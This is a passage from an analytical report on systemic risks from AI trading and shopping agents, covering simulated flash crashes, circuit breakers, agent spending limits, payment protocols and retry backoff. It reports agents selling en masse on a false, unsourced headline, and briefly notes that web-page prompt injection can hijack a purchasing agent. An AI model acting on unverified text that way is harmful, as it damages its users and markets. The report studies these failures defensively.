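The size of the error is puzzling, however. If noise traders left the price near its $100 starting point, their average error would be about $10. Agents that fully believed the commentary would be wrong by roughly $20 to $30, two or three times as much, not five to seven times. Either the agents pushed the price well past the level the commentary implied, or the noise traders' error was smaller than this rough estimate. Ross and colleagues ran each condition only three times in this experiment. The commentary also included instructions, so the result partly measures obedience rather than judgement.

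### One false headline and 400 agents

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, studied a much faster kind of failure. They first asked three models to manage 300 shares in 108 market situations, three times each. Half the situations included a false, unsourced headline saying that regulators were investigating the company's accounts. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time they saw the headline, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole position.

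The models behaved less alike when there was no headline. Luna never traded. DeepSeek usually sold after a steep fall if its shares were already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall, but sometimes sold if it was losing money.

Wang and Saxena then simulated an hour of trading in one stock with a true value of $100. Up to 800 agents bought and sold with the probabilities measured in the first test. Each agent made a decision every four minutes, the time a published AI trading system took, and the agents' turns were spread over that interval. Value traders bought 80 shares a second for each dollar the price was below $100.

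That rate largely determines how far the price drops. The price settles where value traders buy as fast as everyone else sells, so

fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second / 80.

To imitate the 2010 flash crash, the researchers had a program sell 220,000 shares in five minutes, or about 733 a second. The formula predicts a fall of $9.17, and the simulated price fell 9.2%.

The headline reached 14 out of every 15 agents. With 400 agents trading in blocks of 300 shares, that means sales of up to 112,000 shares within about four minutes, or 467 a second, and a predicted price fall of $5.83. The price's lowest point averaged about 9.6% below the true value. The simulated price reacted up to five times as strongly when it was already volatile. With this extra sensitivity, 200 DeepSeek agents crashed the market in more than 90% of runs, compared with none without it.

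Wang and Saxena counted any fall of at least 5% as a flash crash. The headline caused a crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, and in every run with 300 or more agents, whichever model they used. A separate program that sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowered the price by 2.6%. The 400 agents sold slightly fewer shares but lowered the price further because they sold more than twice as fast.

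Agents could also deepen a crash that they had not started. In the simulation of the 2010 crash, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the price fall from 9.2% to 17.3%. Some agents sold when the falling price put their positions into loss, and their sales lowered the price further, which put other agents into loss. Gemini agents deepened the fall only to 10.8%, and Luna agents had no effect. When the DeepSeek agents made decisions every minute instead of every four minutes, the price fell 35.9%, because they sold again before value traders could absorb the previous sales.

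Fixed probabilities might have missed how agents react to a crash in progress, so the researchers had Luna make live decisions for each agent in the ten minutes after the headline. The market crashed in nine of ten runs with 200 agents and in all five with 400, the same as before.

### Why the price-band pause did not start

Wang and Saxena also added the American price-band rule, Limit Up-Limit Down, to their market. It did not trigger a pause in any of the 300 headline runs, which used 200 or 400 agents.

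The band lies 5% below the average price of the last five minutes, and the agents' orders took four minutes to arrive, so the average fell along with the price. If the price slid evenly from $100 to $92 over four minutes, the five-minute average would end at $96.80 and the lower band at $91.96, just below the price. The actual falls were more uneven, but the price has to stay at the band for 15 seconds to trigger a pause, so a brief drop is not enough. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price still fell 8.2%.

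The real rule might have done somewhat better. In the simulation, as Wang and Saxena describe it, the band follows the five-minute average continuously. The real band moves in steps of at least 1%, so it can lag behind. In the example above, a reference price 1% higher would put the lower band at about $92.90, and the slide would reach it. The finding that no run paused is therefore sensitive to a small simplification. Even so, a band that follows recent prices can miss a fall spread over several minutes.

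The simulated 2010 crash was faster, and the rule triggered about two pauses per run. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the rule reduced the fall from 17.3% to 12.9%, still larger than the 9.2% fall without any agents.

### Order freezes, hard limits and stop-losses

Wang and Saxena tested three controls that apply to the agents instead of the whole market. An *order freeze* stops agents from placing orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp one-minute fall. *Hard limits* cap each agent at 300 shares and stop it from trading once it has lost 3% of the value of a full position. Software outside the language model enforces the freeze and the limits. *Corroboration* requires agents to ignore a headline until a second source confirms it. The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

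| Control | False headline | Sale of 120,000 shares | Imitation of 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Price-band pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Corroboration | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Order freeze and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

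Together, the freeze and the hard limits prevented the headline crashes and removed the agents' effect on the other two falls. With hard limits alone, 6% of the headline runs still crashed, because the agents sold before they had lost anything and the limits acted too late. Corroboration had no effect when agents were reacting to prices.

The comparison between the freeze and the price-band pause is unequal. The freeze starts after the price falls by three standard deviations of a calm minute's price changes. On the published settings, that is a fraction of a percent, so the freeze starts long before the price reaches a 5% band. It also stops only the agents, while value traders keep buying. An exchange could not set a market-wide pause that tight without constantly halting trade.

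Even for the agents, the tight threshold triggers freezes when there is no shock. In an hour without one, the freeze stopped 400 Gemini agents an average of 2.4 times because their own purchases moved the price. A threshold of five standard deviations reduced this to 1.5 times and still protected the market nearly as well.

The outcome depended heavily on what happened when an agent reached its loss limit. The researchers replaced the rule that stops an agent at a 3% loss with a stop-loss, which sells the agent's shares at the same point. The price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, because the first forced sales pushed other agents past their limits and those agents sold too. With hundreds of agents trading the same share, the stop-loss was the most destructive rule in the study, although it is a sensible precaution for a single investor.

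Wang and Saxena cut the share's true value by 8% to test whether a freeze would trap investors in an overpriced share. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price roughly 10% below the new value, and the investors who owned the agents lost more than if they had done nothing. With the freeze and hard limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value.

Spreading out the agents' orders also helped, up to a point. When each agent made decisions on its own cycle of one to ten minutes, the headline crashed the market in 13% of runs with 400 agents, but in 97% with 600. Mixing the three models made almost no difference after the headline, because all three sold. It did limit the fall to 12.8% in the imitation of the 2010 crash, because a third of the agents were running Luna and did not react to prices.

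### Which remedies reduced selling by AI-managed portfolios

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) models a slower market, in which AI agents manage people's savings and trade once a day. The model has 20 large American shares, and their underlying price movements are drawn from 1990 to 2022. Agents form opinions about each share, but most of the automated selling comes from two risk rules. Half of the agents reduce their holdings when prices become more volatile, and 30% halve theirs after a 15% loss.

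Kohli measured how far the agents' own trading pushed down the whole market in the worst 1% of five-day periods. When agents managed 5% of the market, this fall was 1.41%. Agents that checked risk daily and traded immediately caused a fall roughly 1.5 to 2 times as large as did an older kind of automated adviser that worked from the same opinions but reviewed each client monthly. The next table shows how much each remedy changed the fall.

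| Remedy | Change in worst-case fall |
|---|---|
| Spread clients equally over ten AI providers | No measurable change |
| Tailor opinions more closely to each client | +6% |
| Add strong random noise to agents' opinions | +12% |
| Spread each trade over five days | −24% |
| Cap agents' total trading on heavy days | −35% |
| Vary the settings of the risk rules | −52% |
| Combine the cap, the slower trades and the varied settings | −63% |

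Using models from different providers did not help because the agents' opinions mostly move money between shares. An agent that turns against one company sells that company's shares and buys another's, so the total invested stays much the same. The risk rules make an agent sell everything at once, and they respond to the same volatility whichever company built the model. Varying the rules' settings makes agents sell on different days, or not at all.

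In the experiments with two servers, private random numbers helped agents spread out by changing the decision that was causing the crowding. Kohli's random noise failed because it changed the agents' opinions but left their risk rules untouched, and it made them trade about ten times as much.

The strictest cap on trading reduced the worst-case fall by 59% but restricted trading on more than half of all days. A looser cap, combined with the other two measures, applied on only 0.7% of days because those measures had already dispersed the selling.

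Using several providers helps when only one of them makes a mistake. In Kohli's model, the market fell by 1.05% when a provider with 80% of clients read the news too pessimistically, but by only 0.19% when one of ten equal providers made the same mistake. When all the providers made it, the market fell by about 1.2%, whether one provider dominated or all ten were equal. Ross and colleagues' second experiment is close to this last case, since every agent read the same commentary.

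Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 fall by 8.6 percentage points, or by 2.5 points with the combined remedies. In the slower 2008 crisis, they made the fall 1.5 points shallower, because they had sold early and were buying again before the market reached its lowest point.

The agents in this model follow rules and are not language models. Kohli set the similarity of their opinions using Ross and colleagues' estimate, so the model cannot confirm that estimate. The worst-case fall also varies between sets of runs that appear to have the same settings, from 1.41% in one comparison to 1.95% in another. The combined remedy is more robust, with a reduction of 59% to 70% under 14 alternative assumptions.

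In the theoretical paper *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about remedies. They argue that monitoring and circuit breakers cannot remove the risk from a shared model, and that only limiting reliance on it beforehand can. Their proof assumes irreversible events that no control can intercept once they begin, so it is unsurprising that later controls fail. In Kohli's model, by contrast, the selling happens in stages, so a control could interrupt it.

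### Experiments where AI agents looked steadier than people

The best case for AI traders comes from experiments that compare them with people. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a 2009 herding experiment, replacing its 32 finance professionals with four language models. Each trader gets a private hint about whether an asset is worth 0 or 100. The hint is right 70% of the time, and the trader also sees what earlier traders did. Herding means ignoring the hint and copying the earlier traders.

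The AI agents followed their own hints in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the game, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. When the agents ignored a hint, they usually traded against the crowd. In one case, agents bought after a bad hint when the price had fallen to 15.52. They reasoned that a bad hint still left a 30% chance that the asset was worth 100, so its expected value was 30, but they overlooked the information in everyone else's sales.

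Agents like these could steady a market that was falling for no good reason. But the experiment gave each agent a different hint, which removes the main danger in Ross and colleagues' and Wang and Saxena's simulations. If four hundred agents ignore one another but trust the same false headline, they will all sell, even though none of them is herding in Hansen and Lee's sense. The agents' independence also depended on their instructions. When the researchers told them when copying was profitable, the share of decisions in which they copied rose from zero to 47% in one version of the game.

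*Ex Machina*, a study by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues published by the European Central Bank, found that even identical agents can disagree. In the experiment, 30 AI investors each held one of a fund's 50 shares and chose whether to cash in or stay. Cashing in pays 1, and staying pays more if the fund does well. But every withdrawal forces the fund to sell assets at a loss, so the best choice depends on what the others will do. At one level of performance, staying pays 1.20 if nobody else leaves, 1.00 if 20 others leave and about 0.79 if all 29 do.

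The researchers simulated every investor with DeepSeek's R1 model, using the same prompt and a randomness setting of zero. When the fund was clearly weak or clearly strong, all the investors made the same choice. When it was between those extremes, some left the fund and others stayed, because they reasoned differently about what the rest would do. Giving each investor a slightly different private estimate of the fund's performance made their decisions more consistent, as economic theory predicts.

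Simpler trial-and-error algorithms coordinated better but did more harm. When the fund might pay nothing, they often cashed in even though staying was better on average. They had learned from a few bad outcomes to avoid staying, and they rarely tried it again. Anand and colleagues' comparison suggests that "AI traders" is too broad a category for predicting stability.

Tests of price bubbles have given mixed results. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, used a classic experiment in which traders can work out that a share is worth exactly 14, yet human groups often push its price far higher. The average price was typically about 21 away from the true value across 19 human markets, and less than 1 away in markets of Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o agents. Markets of GPT-3.5 or Grok-2 agents were 4 to 5 away and produced small bubbles. When the researchers mixed six models in one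 market, two of three runs stayed near 14 and the third produced a bubble.

*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports bubbles in both single-model and mixed markets. Prices rose above the share's true value in the early rounds and later fell. The published price path averages all the models, so some may have priced the share well. Still, the result makes it hard to claim that AI traders generally prevent bubbles.

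The structure of a market can matter as much as the traders. In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025), del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes had groups of six GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 agents forecast a price that depended on their own forecasts. High forecasts raised the price in one market, as in speculation on shares, and lowered it in the other, as when farmers expect high prices and grow too much. The stable price was 60 in both, but if all six agents forecast 80, the price would be about 79 in the first market and 41 in the second.

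A shared forecasting mistake therefore brings the price close to the mistaken forecast in the first market, where the loop gain is about 0.95, but is immediately obvious in the second. Like human groups, the agents converged on 60 more slowly in the first market, though their forecasts varied less than people's.

### How much the assumptions decide

The figure of 400 agents in Wang and Saxena's headline result means little unless the reader knows that those agents together held $12 million of a thinly traded share and all made decisions on the same four-minute cycle. In a market five times as deep, it took 1,500 agents to crash the price in every run. Robinhood, an American broker, reported more than 150,000 accounts with AI trading agents by September 2026, so 1,500 accounts is a plausible number, but it is implausible that they would all hold the same share on one model's advice.

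The results depend just as much on assumptions about buyers. In the simulation of the 2010 crash with 400 DeepSeek agents, the price fell 17.3%. Halving the number of value traders increased the fall to 31.6%, and doubling it reduced the fall to 8.6%. These traders always know the true value and never leave the market, whereas many real buyers withdrew in 2010. On the other hand, a real 17% drop without any news might attract bargain hunters whom the simulation leaves out.

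Ross and colleagues' market has a different limitation. Its price responds to the *average* order, so doubling the number of agents does not double the pressure on the price. The simulation can therefore show the effect of increasing the share of AI traders, but not the effect of increasing the total number of traders.

Pham and Ngo (2026), in *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation*, show that such models can be highly sensitive to assumptions about how traders behave. In their simulations of Bitcoin trading, 17.6% of runs crashed when a language model that had seen market data suggested the assumptions, compared with 0.8% when the assumptions were drawn evenly from the possible range.

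Wang and Saxena ran each setting 50 times, which shows that their results are not flukes of random timing, but all 50 runs used the same assumptions about buyers and price impact. Their tests of 14 alternative settings are more informative, and the freeze and hard limits worked in all of them. Wang and Saxena's simulation and Ross and colleagues' each include only one company's shares, so neither can show selling that spreads from one company to another.

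The largest gap is that none of these experiments compares AI agents with people when traders all receive the same false information. People also sell on hoaxes. In 2000, a fake press release wiped $2.2 billion off the value of the technology company Emulex in 16 minutes. Ross and colleagues compare AI agents with random traders who read nothing, and Wang and Saxena compare a market that has agents with one that has none. The studies by Hansen and Lee and by Henning and colleagues compare AI agents with people, but without misleading news. These experiments therefore show that AI agents can crash a simulated market, but not that they would do so more easily than the people they replace.

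### Project Logos

Central banks are concerned enough to build their own simulation. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that agents could amplify volatility in a crisis if they all responded alike (The Business Times, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*, June 2026). In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned that AI trading agents could also collude and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026).

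The Bank of England is working with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements on a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers. The three institutions will compare the models with managers that follow fixed rules, and look for conditions that make the models' decisions more or less correlated (BIS, *Project Logos*, 2026). BIS listed the project as ongoing in June 2026 and appears to have published no results by early December.

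The comparison with rule-based managers could show whether language models add a risk that ordinary automated trading doesn't have. It would not show how language models compare with human managers who receive the same news.

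## What limits can agents, sellers and payment systems apply on their own?

Software around each agent enforced the hard limits in Wang and Saxena's simulated share market, so they needed no exchange or regulator. Purchasing agents can have similar limits, and so can the shops and payment companies that handle their orders. These controls can contain one faulty agent quite well, but they do much less to contain a crowd of agents that are all working properly.

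### Limits around the agent

The simplest limit is a budget. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of technical rules for payments by agents, lets a user sign one in advance. Under AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the user can also cap the amount of each payment and the number of payments, and restrict payments to listed sellers and a range of dates.

AP2 adds each approved payment to a running total and has no rule for subtracting refunds, so a $100 budget stops a runaway chain of transactions after $100 of payments, even if all the money keeps coming back. The drawback is that someone with a $100 budget who returns a $90 coat must sign a new permission before the agent can buy another.

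A cap on each payment works better against price spirals. In the invented example of the heater whose price rises by 5% with every round of orders, agents capped at 1.5 times the starting price stop buying after the ninth rise. The buyer may then go without a heater in a cold week, when the higher price might have been worth paying.

A cap on orders per hour stops a runaway chain much sooner than a budget does. The accounting agent that made 15,000 paid requests in under an hour spent about $3.33 on each, so a cap of 20 an hour would have limited its spending to about $67 in that time. Few households would notice a cap of five orders an hour, except perhaps when Christmas shopping, but it would make an agent that buys data one web page at a time almost useless.

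AP2 has no hourly cap, and its shortest fixed interval between payments is a day. A user can get a similar result by signing a permission that allows five payments and expires after an hour, but then has to sign a new one every hour.

Expiry dates on purchase permissions are the most effective agent-level control against correlated demand spikes. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two typical uses of agents, buying shoes once they cost less than $100 and buying concert tickets as soon as they go on sale. Instructions like these accumulate until one event triggers them all. If 1,000 people a day ask their agents to wait for the same shoes to drop below $100, and the permissions last 90 days, up to 90,000 agents could be waiting when the shop cuts the price to $99, compared with at most 7,000 if the permissions last a week.

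A short expiry also cancels requests that people have forgotten about, but people waiting for a sale have to keep renewing theirs or miss it. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, but this gives little guidance when the task is to wait for a discount that may never come.

Finally, the agent can ask its user to approve any purchase above a set amount. This would interrupt a runaway chain of large purchases but not one of small purchases. It can also spread out a spike in orders, because users respond at different times. If 100,000 agents ask for approval at 9:00 and the approvals arrive evenly over four hours, the shop gets about 417 orders a minute instead of 100,000 at once. This helps an overloaded website but not a shop with too little stock, because the total number of orders is the same. A user who is asleep or in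 a meeting may respond too late to get the item.

### 711 warnings at Citigroup

Approval is a weak safeguard if people approve without reading. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading company meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. A person trading securities made this mistake, not an AI agent, but the case shows how differently warnings and hard limits perform. Two British regulators reported their findings in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024).

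The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. Each unit of the share index was worth about $7,700. The trader then checked the total, but the software had lost its price feed and used a price of −1, so the screen showed the −58,000,000 the trader expected.

A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, 65 of them reported hard blocks, which a trader could not override. The trader dismissed the other 646 with a single click. One of these was about the order's total value, which had passed its $100 million threshold, but without the price feed the message gave no figure. A final confirmation box showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

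| Control | Could the trader override it? | Amount stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 646 dismissible warnings | Yes | Nothing |
| Hard blocks on single orders | No | $248 billion |
| Final confirmation box | Yes | Nothing |
| Rejections by the trading system | No | $7 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during the sale | No, but another team could | $163 billion |
| Cancellation by the trader | – | About $25 billion |

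The remaining $1.4 billion of shares went to buyers across Europe in just under 14 minutes. More would have sold if the algorithm had not been spreading the orders over the whole day. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the total value of such orders since 2013, and by 2022 it was set at $4 billion. The FCA concluded that the same limit in London would have cancelled the entire order. London had a hard limit of $2 billion for each company's shares. But the $444 billion covered 349 companies, an average of about $1.3 billion each, so most of the individual orders were small enough to pass.

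Hard limits also need maintenance. One of Citigroup's automatic controls suspended an order if the share price moved by a set percentage. Staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and did not review it until after the mistaken sale. A shopper who raises an agent's budget for Christmas could easily forget to lower it again.

For a purchasing agent, a notification that the user can swipe away is like one of the 646 warnings, while a maximum that the payment company enforces is like the hard blocks. Users will sometimes have good reasons to exceed a hard limit, so they need a way to change it, but doing so should take more than a click on the same pop-up.

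### What shops can control

Shops have their own reasons to limit orders, and several of their controls are older than AI agents.

| Control | What it helps to prevent | Cost to honest buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase limit per customer | One agent emptying the shelves or reordering endlessly | Large families and small firms can't buy enough |
| Waiting room | A demand spike that overloads the website | Delay |
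| Lottery | A race that only the fastest agents win | Most entrants lose, however much they need the item |
| Stock reservation | Selling the same item twice during a spike | Reserved goods look sold out to everyone else |
| Limit on automatic price changes | A price spiral | Cheap goods sell out sooner in a real shortage |

A purchase limit would hardly have helped the maker of the air purifier on that smoky morning. If half a million agents order one purifier each, the orders still total 25 times the 20,000 in stock. The limit also works only if the seller can recognise customers who have several accounts.

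A waiting room is a web page that holds visitors and admits them at a rate the checkout can handle. At 500 buyers a minute, the 20,000 purifiers would sell out in 40 minutes, and the shop would then have to turn away the other 480,000 agents. Long queues used to discourage people who didn't much want the product, but people lose almost no time when an agent waits for them.

In a first-come, first-served queue, the fastest software gets the goods. A lottery removes that advantage and gives each of the half a million agents a 4% chance. But because entering is so easy, agents may enter draws that their users barely care about. If only 100,000 users wanted a purifier, each would have had a 20% chance in a draw limited to that group. A refundable deposit could discourage less interested users, but it would also exclude people who can't spare the money.

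Stock reservation holds an item for a few minutes while the buyer pays. An agent can reserve the same product at five shops and then choose one. If 20,000 agents do this, they reserve 100,000 items but buy only 20,000, and in the meantime other buyers see the product as out of stock. Shops can charge for reservations or shorten them, but shorter reservations could make people lose their items if they type slowly or have trouble with their bank's security check.

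The type of limit a shop puts on price changes matters as much as how tight the limit is. If bordeebook, the Amazon seller that multiplied its price by about 1.27 every day, had limited its increases to 10% a day, the price of its book about flies would still have risen from $135 to $2.2 million, but in 102 days instead of 41. An absolute ceiling, such as three times the last price anyone paid, would have stopped the increases.

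Such a ceiling has a drawback in a real shortage. If a seller can't raise the price of air purifiers during a wildfire, the purifiers go to whoever orders first instead of to those willing to pay more. This helps some buyers but leaves others unable to get one.

### Signed permissions and agent credentials

The payment system is the last place to stop a purchase before the money moves. Its checks don't rely on the agent's judgement, so they also protect users whose agents have gone wrong.

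When an AP2 agent shops alone, the user first approves its limits on a screen run by ordinary software, and this approval produces a digitally signed permission. The agent then finds a product, and the shop signs the final basket and price. The agent adds its own signature, which links the basket to the user's permission. The shop checks that the goods match what the user allowed, and the company that holds the payment details checks the amount and the budget before releasing a payment token.

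AP2 treats every language model as a potential attacker. It assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which instructions on a web page take over the agent, so ordinary software must carry out all the checks. A manipulated agent can still buy the wrong shoes if the permission is vague, but it can't spend more than the user signed for.

The shop can also require the user to return and confirm the purchase before it goes through. AP2 provides for this when the shop is unsure whether it can meet the user's request. A shop could use the same step during a sudden rush. This would slow orders and let people change their minds, but buyers who didn't see the confirmation message in time would miss the purchase.

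Visa's system focuses on identifying the agent. Visa vets agents and gives each approved one its own signature key, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. Under Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications*, the agent signs its requests to the shop, which uses the agent's public key to check that they are genuine and unaltered.

These credentials could help a shop notice that most of a sudden rush comes from one company's agents. If an agent were stuck in a loop, shops could stop accepting its key, though this would also block everyone else who uses the same agent. People who build their own agents or choose a small supplier may have trouble if shops accept only agents that Visa has approved.

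Mastercard has published a draft standard, Verifiable Intent, that it developed with Google. According to Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)*, the standard produces evidence that an agent stayed within the limits its user set. The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google* adds that a shop can use the evidence to decide whether a purchase needs further confirmation. The evidence would also help in a dispute over a single order. It would not reduce a spike of half a million purifier orders, because the users would have authorized every one.

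Signed limits and credentials therefore work mainly against runaway chains and, through maximum prices, against price spirals. So far they cover only part of the market, because AP2 works within a commerce protocol and most of the agent orders Forter counted went through shops' ordinary web pages.

The standards for agent payments are still changing. In September 2026, Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International were working to make their systems compatible (McConvey, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, 2026). EMVCo, which sets the technical standards for chip cards, has drafted a framework that would let the companies involved in a card payment see what the consumer had authorised (PYMNTS, *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments*, 2026).

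### When rejected buyers all come back at once

Limits can cause a new surge when they expire for many agents at once. If a thousand ten-minute reservations begin at 9:00 and nobody pays, the stock reappears at 9:10 and every agent watching the page tries to buy it. An order cap that resets every hour on the hour has a similar effect, because agents that have used up their allowance all wait for 10:00. Counting each agent's orders over the previous 60 minutes avoids the shared reset, but agents that bought at the same time will still be able to buy again at the same time.

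Rejections are the most common cause of many agents acting at once. If an overloaded shop tells every agent to try again in 60 seconds, it will get a second surge a minute later. AP2 prevents double purchases by forbidding an agent to reuse a permission until it has proof that the first attempt failed. But it sets no waiting time after that, so thousands of agents whose payments fail in the same second can all try again in the next.

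The standard engineering remedy is exponential backoff with jitter. After each rejection, the software waits for a random time before retrying, and the maximum wait doubles with every failure. The random waits spread out the retries, and the doubling makes them less frequent until the shop can handle them, without any agent needing to know how many others there are.

Suppose 10,000 agents order in the same second from a shop that has plenty of stock but can process only 100 orders a second. The agents wait up to 10 seconds before their first retry, then up to 20, 40 and 80 seconds before later ones. For simplicity, assume each round of retries ends before the next begins.

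| Attempt | Random wait | Agents trying | Average orders per second | Orders accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 2 | Up to 10 seconds | 9,900 | 990 | 1,000 |
| 3 | Up to 20 seconds | 8,900 | 445 | 2,000 |
| 4 | Up to 40 seconds | 6,900 | 173 | 4,000 |
| 5 | Up to 80 seconds | 2,900 | 36 | 2,900 |

The shop accepts every order within about two and a half minutes, after 38,600 attempts. If all the rejected agents instead waited exactly 10 seconds each time, the shop would still accept only 100 orders per round, so serving everyone would take 16 and a half minutes and 505,000 attempts.

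Growing delays without randomness would be even worse. The agents would return together after 10 seconds, then 20, then 40, and so on. After ten retries, nearly three hours would have passed, and the shop would have accepted only 1,100 orders.

The random wait should come from ordinary code rather than the language model, because some models in the server experiments ignored the random numbers in their prompts. Each agent also needs a different wait, or they would all return at the same time.

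Honest buyers whose agents wait between retries lose a little time, and they may lose the product to someone whose agent doesn't wait. When stock is short, every agent's owner gains by retrying faster. A shop can remove this incentive by giving each rejected agent its own return time and ignoring the agent's requests until then. If the product has sold out, the shop should say so clearly, because even well-spaced retries are then pointless.

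### A thousand agents within their budgets

Suppose a small shop has 50 air purifiers at $150 each, and a thousand agents rank it first. Each agent has a $200 budget and a valid signature, has bought nothing else that day, and orders one purifier. Every order passes the checks on the agent and the payment, although the orders total $150,000 and ask for 20 times the shop's stock.

The shop can protect its website with a waiting room and reject 950 of the orders. But the rejected agents still have purifiers to buy, so they move to the next shop on their lists, which are nearly the same. If that shop also has 50, it sells out too, and 900 agents move to a third. Even though each shop's limits work as intended, the agents can empty 20 shops in turn, and no shop gets a warning before they arrive.

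Companies that supply agents could reduce the rush by limiting how many orders their own agents send to one shop each minute. Meta would be in the best position to do this because it accounts for more than half of the agent orders on Forter's network. But its limit would not cover orders from Grok or ChatGPT, so Muse users might lose the last purifiers to people using those agents.

Reid and colleagues point out that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation can control. At Citigroup, a limit on the total could have stopped the mistaken sale because one system held all 349 orders. But no company holds all the orders of a thousand agents supplied by different firms and buying from different shops.

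## Could a market-wide pause work for purchasing agents?

A market-wide pause would act on total demand, not just one company's share of it. On stock exchanges, pauses seem to help traders find a sensible price, though researchers disagree about how calm the market is afterwards. Shops have different problems from exchanges, so a pause that works on an exchange may do little for shops.

### How shopping differs from trading

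A share trades at nearly the same price everywhere, and trading software receives each change almost at once, so a sharp fall can trigger sales across the whole market. Shops set their own prices, so one shop's pricing mistake spreads only if other sellers' software copies it or buyers' agents react to it.

Most shoppers keep what they buy, but traders can resell what they have just bought, as high-frequency firms did in 2010 when they passed 27,000 contracts around in 14 seconds. Shoppers also don't have to return goods when prices fall, whereas some investors buy shares with borrowed money and have to sell when the price drops, which lowers it further.

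A run of purchases ends when a shop's stock runs out, although late buyers get nothing. Mistaken purchases are also easier to undo than mistaken trades. Shops will usually take goods back, whereas after the 2010 flash crash the exchanges cancelled only trades at least 60% away from the earlier price. Orders can reach a shop as fast as they reach an exchange, but the goods still take hours or days to move.

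An investor who has to wait out a 15-minute pause may get a worse price, but a parent who can't order infant formula during a pause, or a hospital that can't rent extra computing power, may suffer harm that a later discount can't repair.

The table applies these comparisons to five markets in which personal agents could act. The ratings are rough judgements, not measurements.

| | Groceries | Event tickets | Energy tariffs | Cloud computing | Bank deposits |
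|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices that all buyers watch | Few | Yes, on resale sites | Yes, on comparison sites | Some | Yes, interest rates |
| Resale | Rare | Common | None | Rare | None |
| Borrowing that forces sales | None | Little | Little | Little | A lot, by the bank |
| Limit on supply | Shops restock in days | Fixed | Loose | Tight for hours or longer | Tight once cash runs low |
| Ease of reversal | Low for fresh food | Low | Fairly high | High for unused time | High, unless the bank fails |
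| Speed of the whole transaction | Hours | Seconds | Days or weeks | Seconds | Seconds or minutes |
| Harm from an hour's delay | Usually low | Low | Very low | High for vital services | High when payments are due |

A fast cascade is unlikely in groceries or energy tariffs. A supermarket can run out of flour in an afternoon, but the shortage takes time to spread, and switching energy suppliers is slow enough that people have time to notice a problem. Tickets will almost certainly see sudden surges in demand, and resale could then send prices spiraling, but one concert selling out seldom causes others to sell out.

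### Deposits and computing power

A cascade is most plausible in bank deposits, because each withdrawal can make the remaining depositors worse off. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $1,000 million. It has $100 million in cash and $950 million in loans and bonds, which fetch only 90% of their value in a hurried sale. If depositors withdraw $550 million, the bank pays out its cash and sells $500 million of assets to raise the other $450 million. It then has $450 million of assets and owes $450 million to depositors, so it can't repay everyone in full if more of them withdraw and it has to sell at a discount again.

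An agent that expects more than 55% of the money to leave has a good reason to move its user's savings first. Deposit insurance removes most of that reason for ordinary households, but their agents might still move insured savings for a slightly higher interest rate, and enough such moves could start the forced sales.

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 that AI agents could speed up deposit runs, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Federal Reserve Governor Warns Agents Could Speed Up Bank Runs* (2026) adds that Barr thought a run could develop in minutes if many agents acted together. The runs Barr described were hypothetical, but he said major banks had already reported agents trying to act inside customers' accounts.

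Cloud computing, the renting of computing power over the internet, comes second. Software can order it in seconds without waiting for a delivery, and a shortage can spread because many other businesses depend on it. An imagined disaster on Bruce Schneier's website, set in July 2028, begins this way, with agents all renting servers from the same few competitors. Cloud companies can refuse new orders, which reduces damage to their own systems but leaves the rejected customers looking elsewhere.

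The markets that most resemble a stock exchange, those for savings and cloud computing, differ from the markets for the air purifiers and televisions that people send their agents to buy. Moving savings is not shopping, and companies buy most cloud computing.

### What should trigger the pause?

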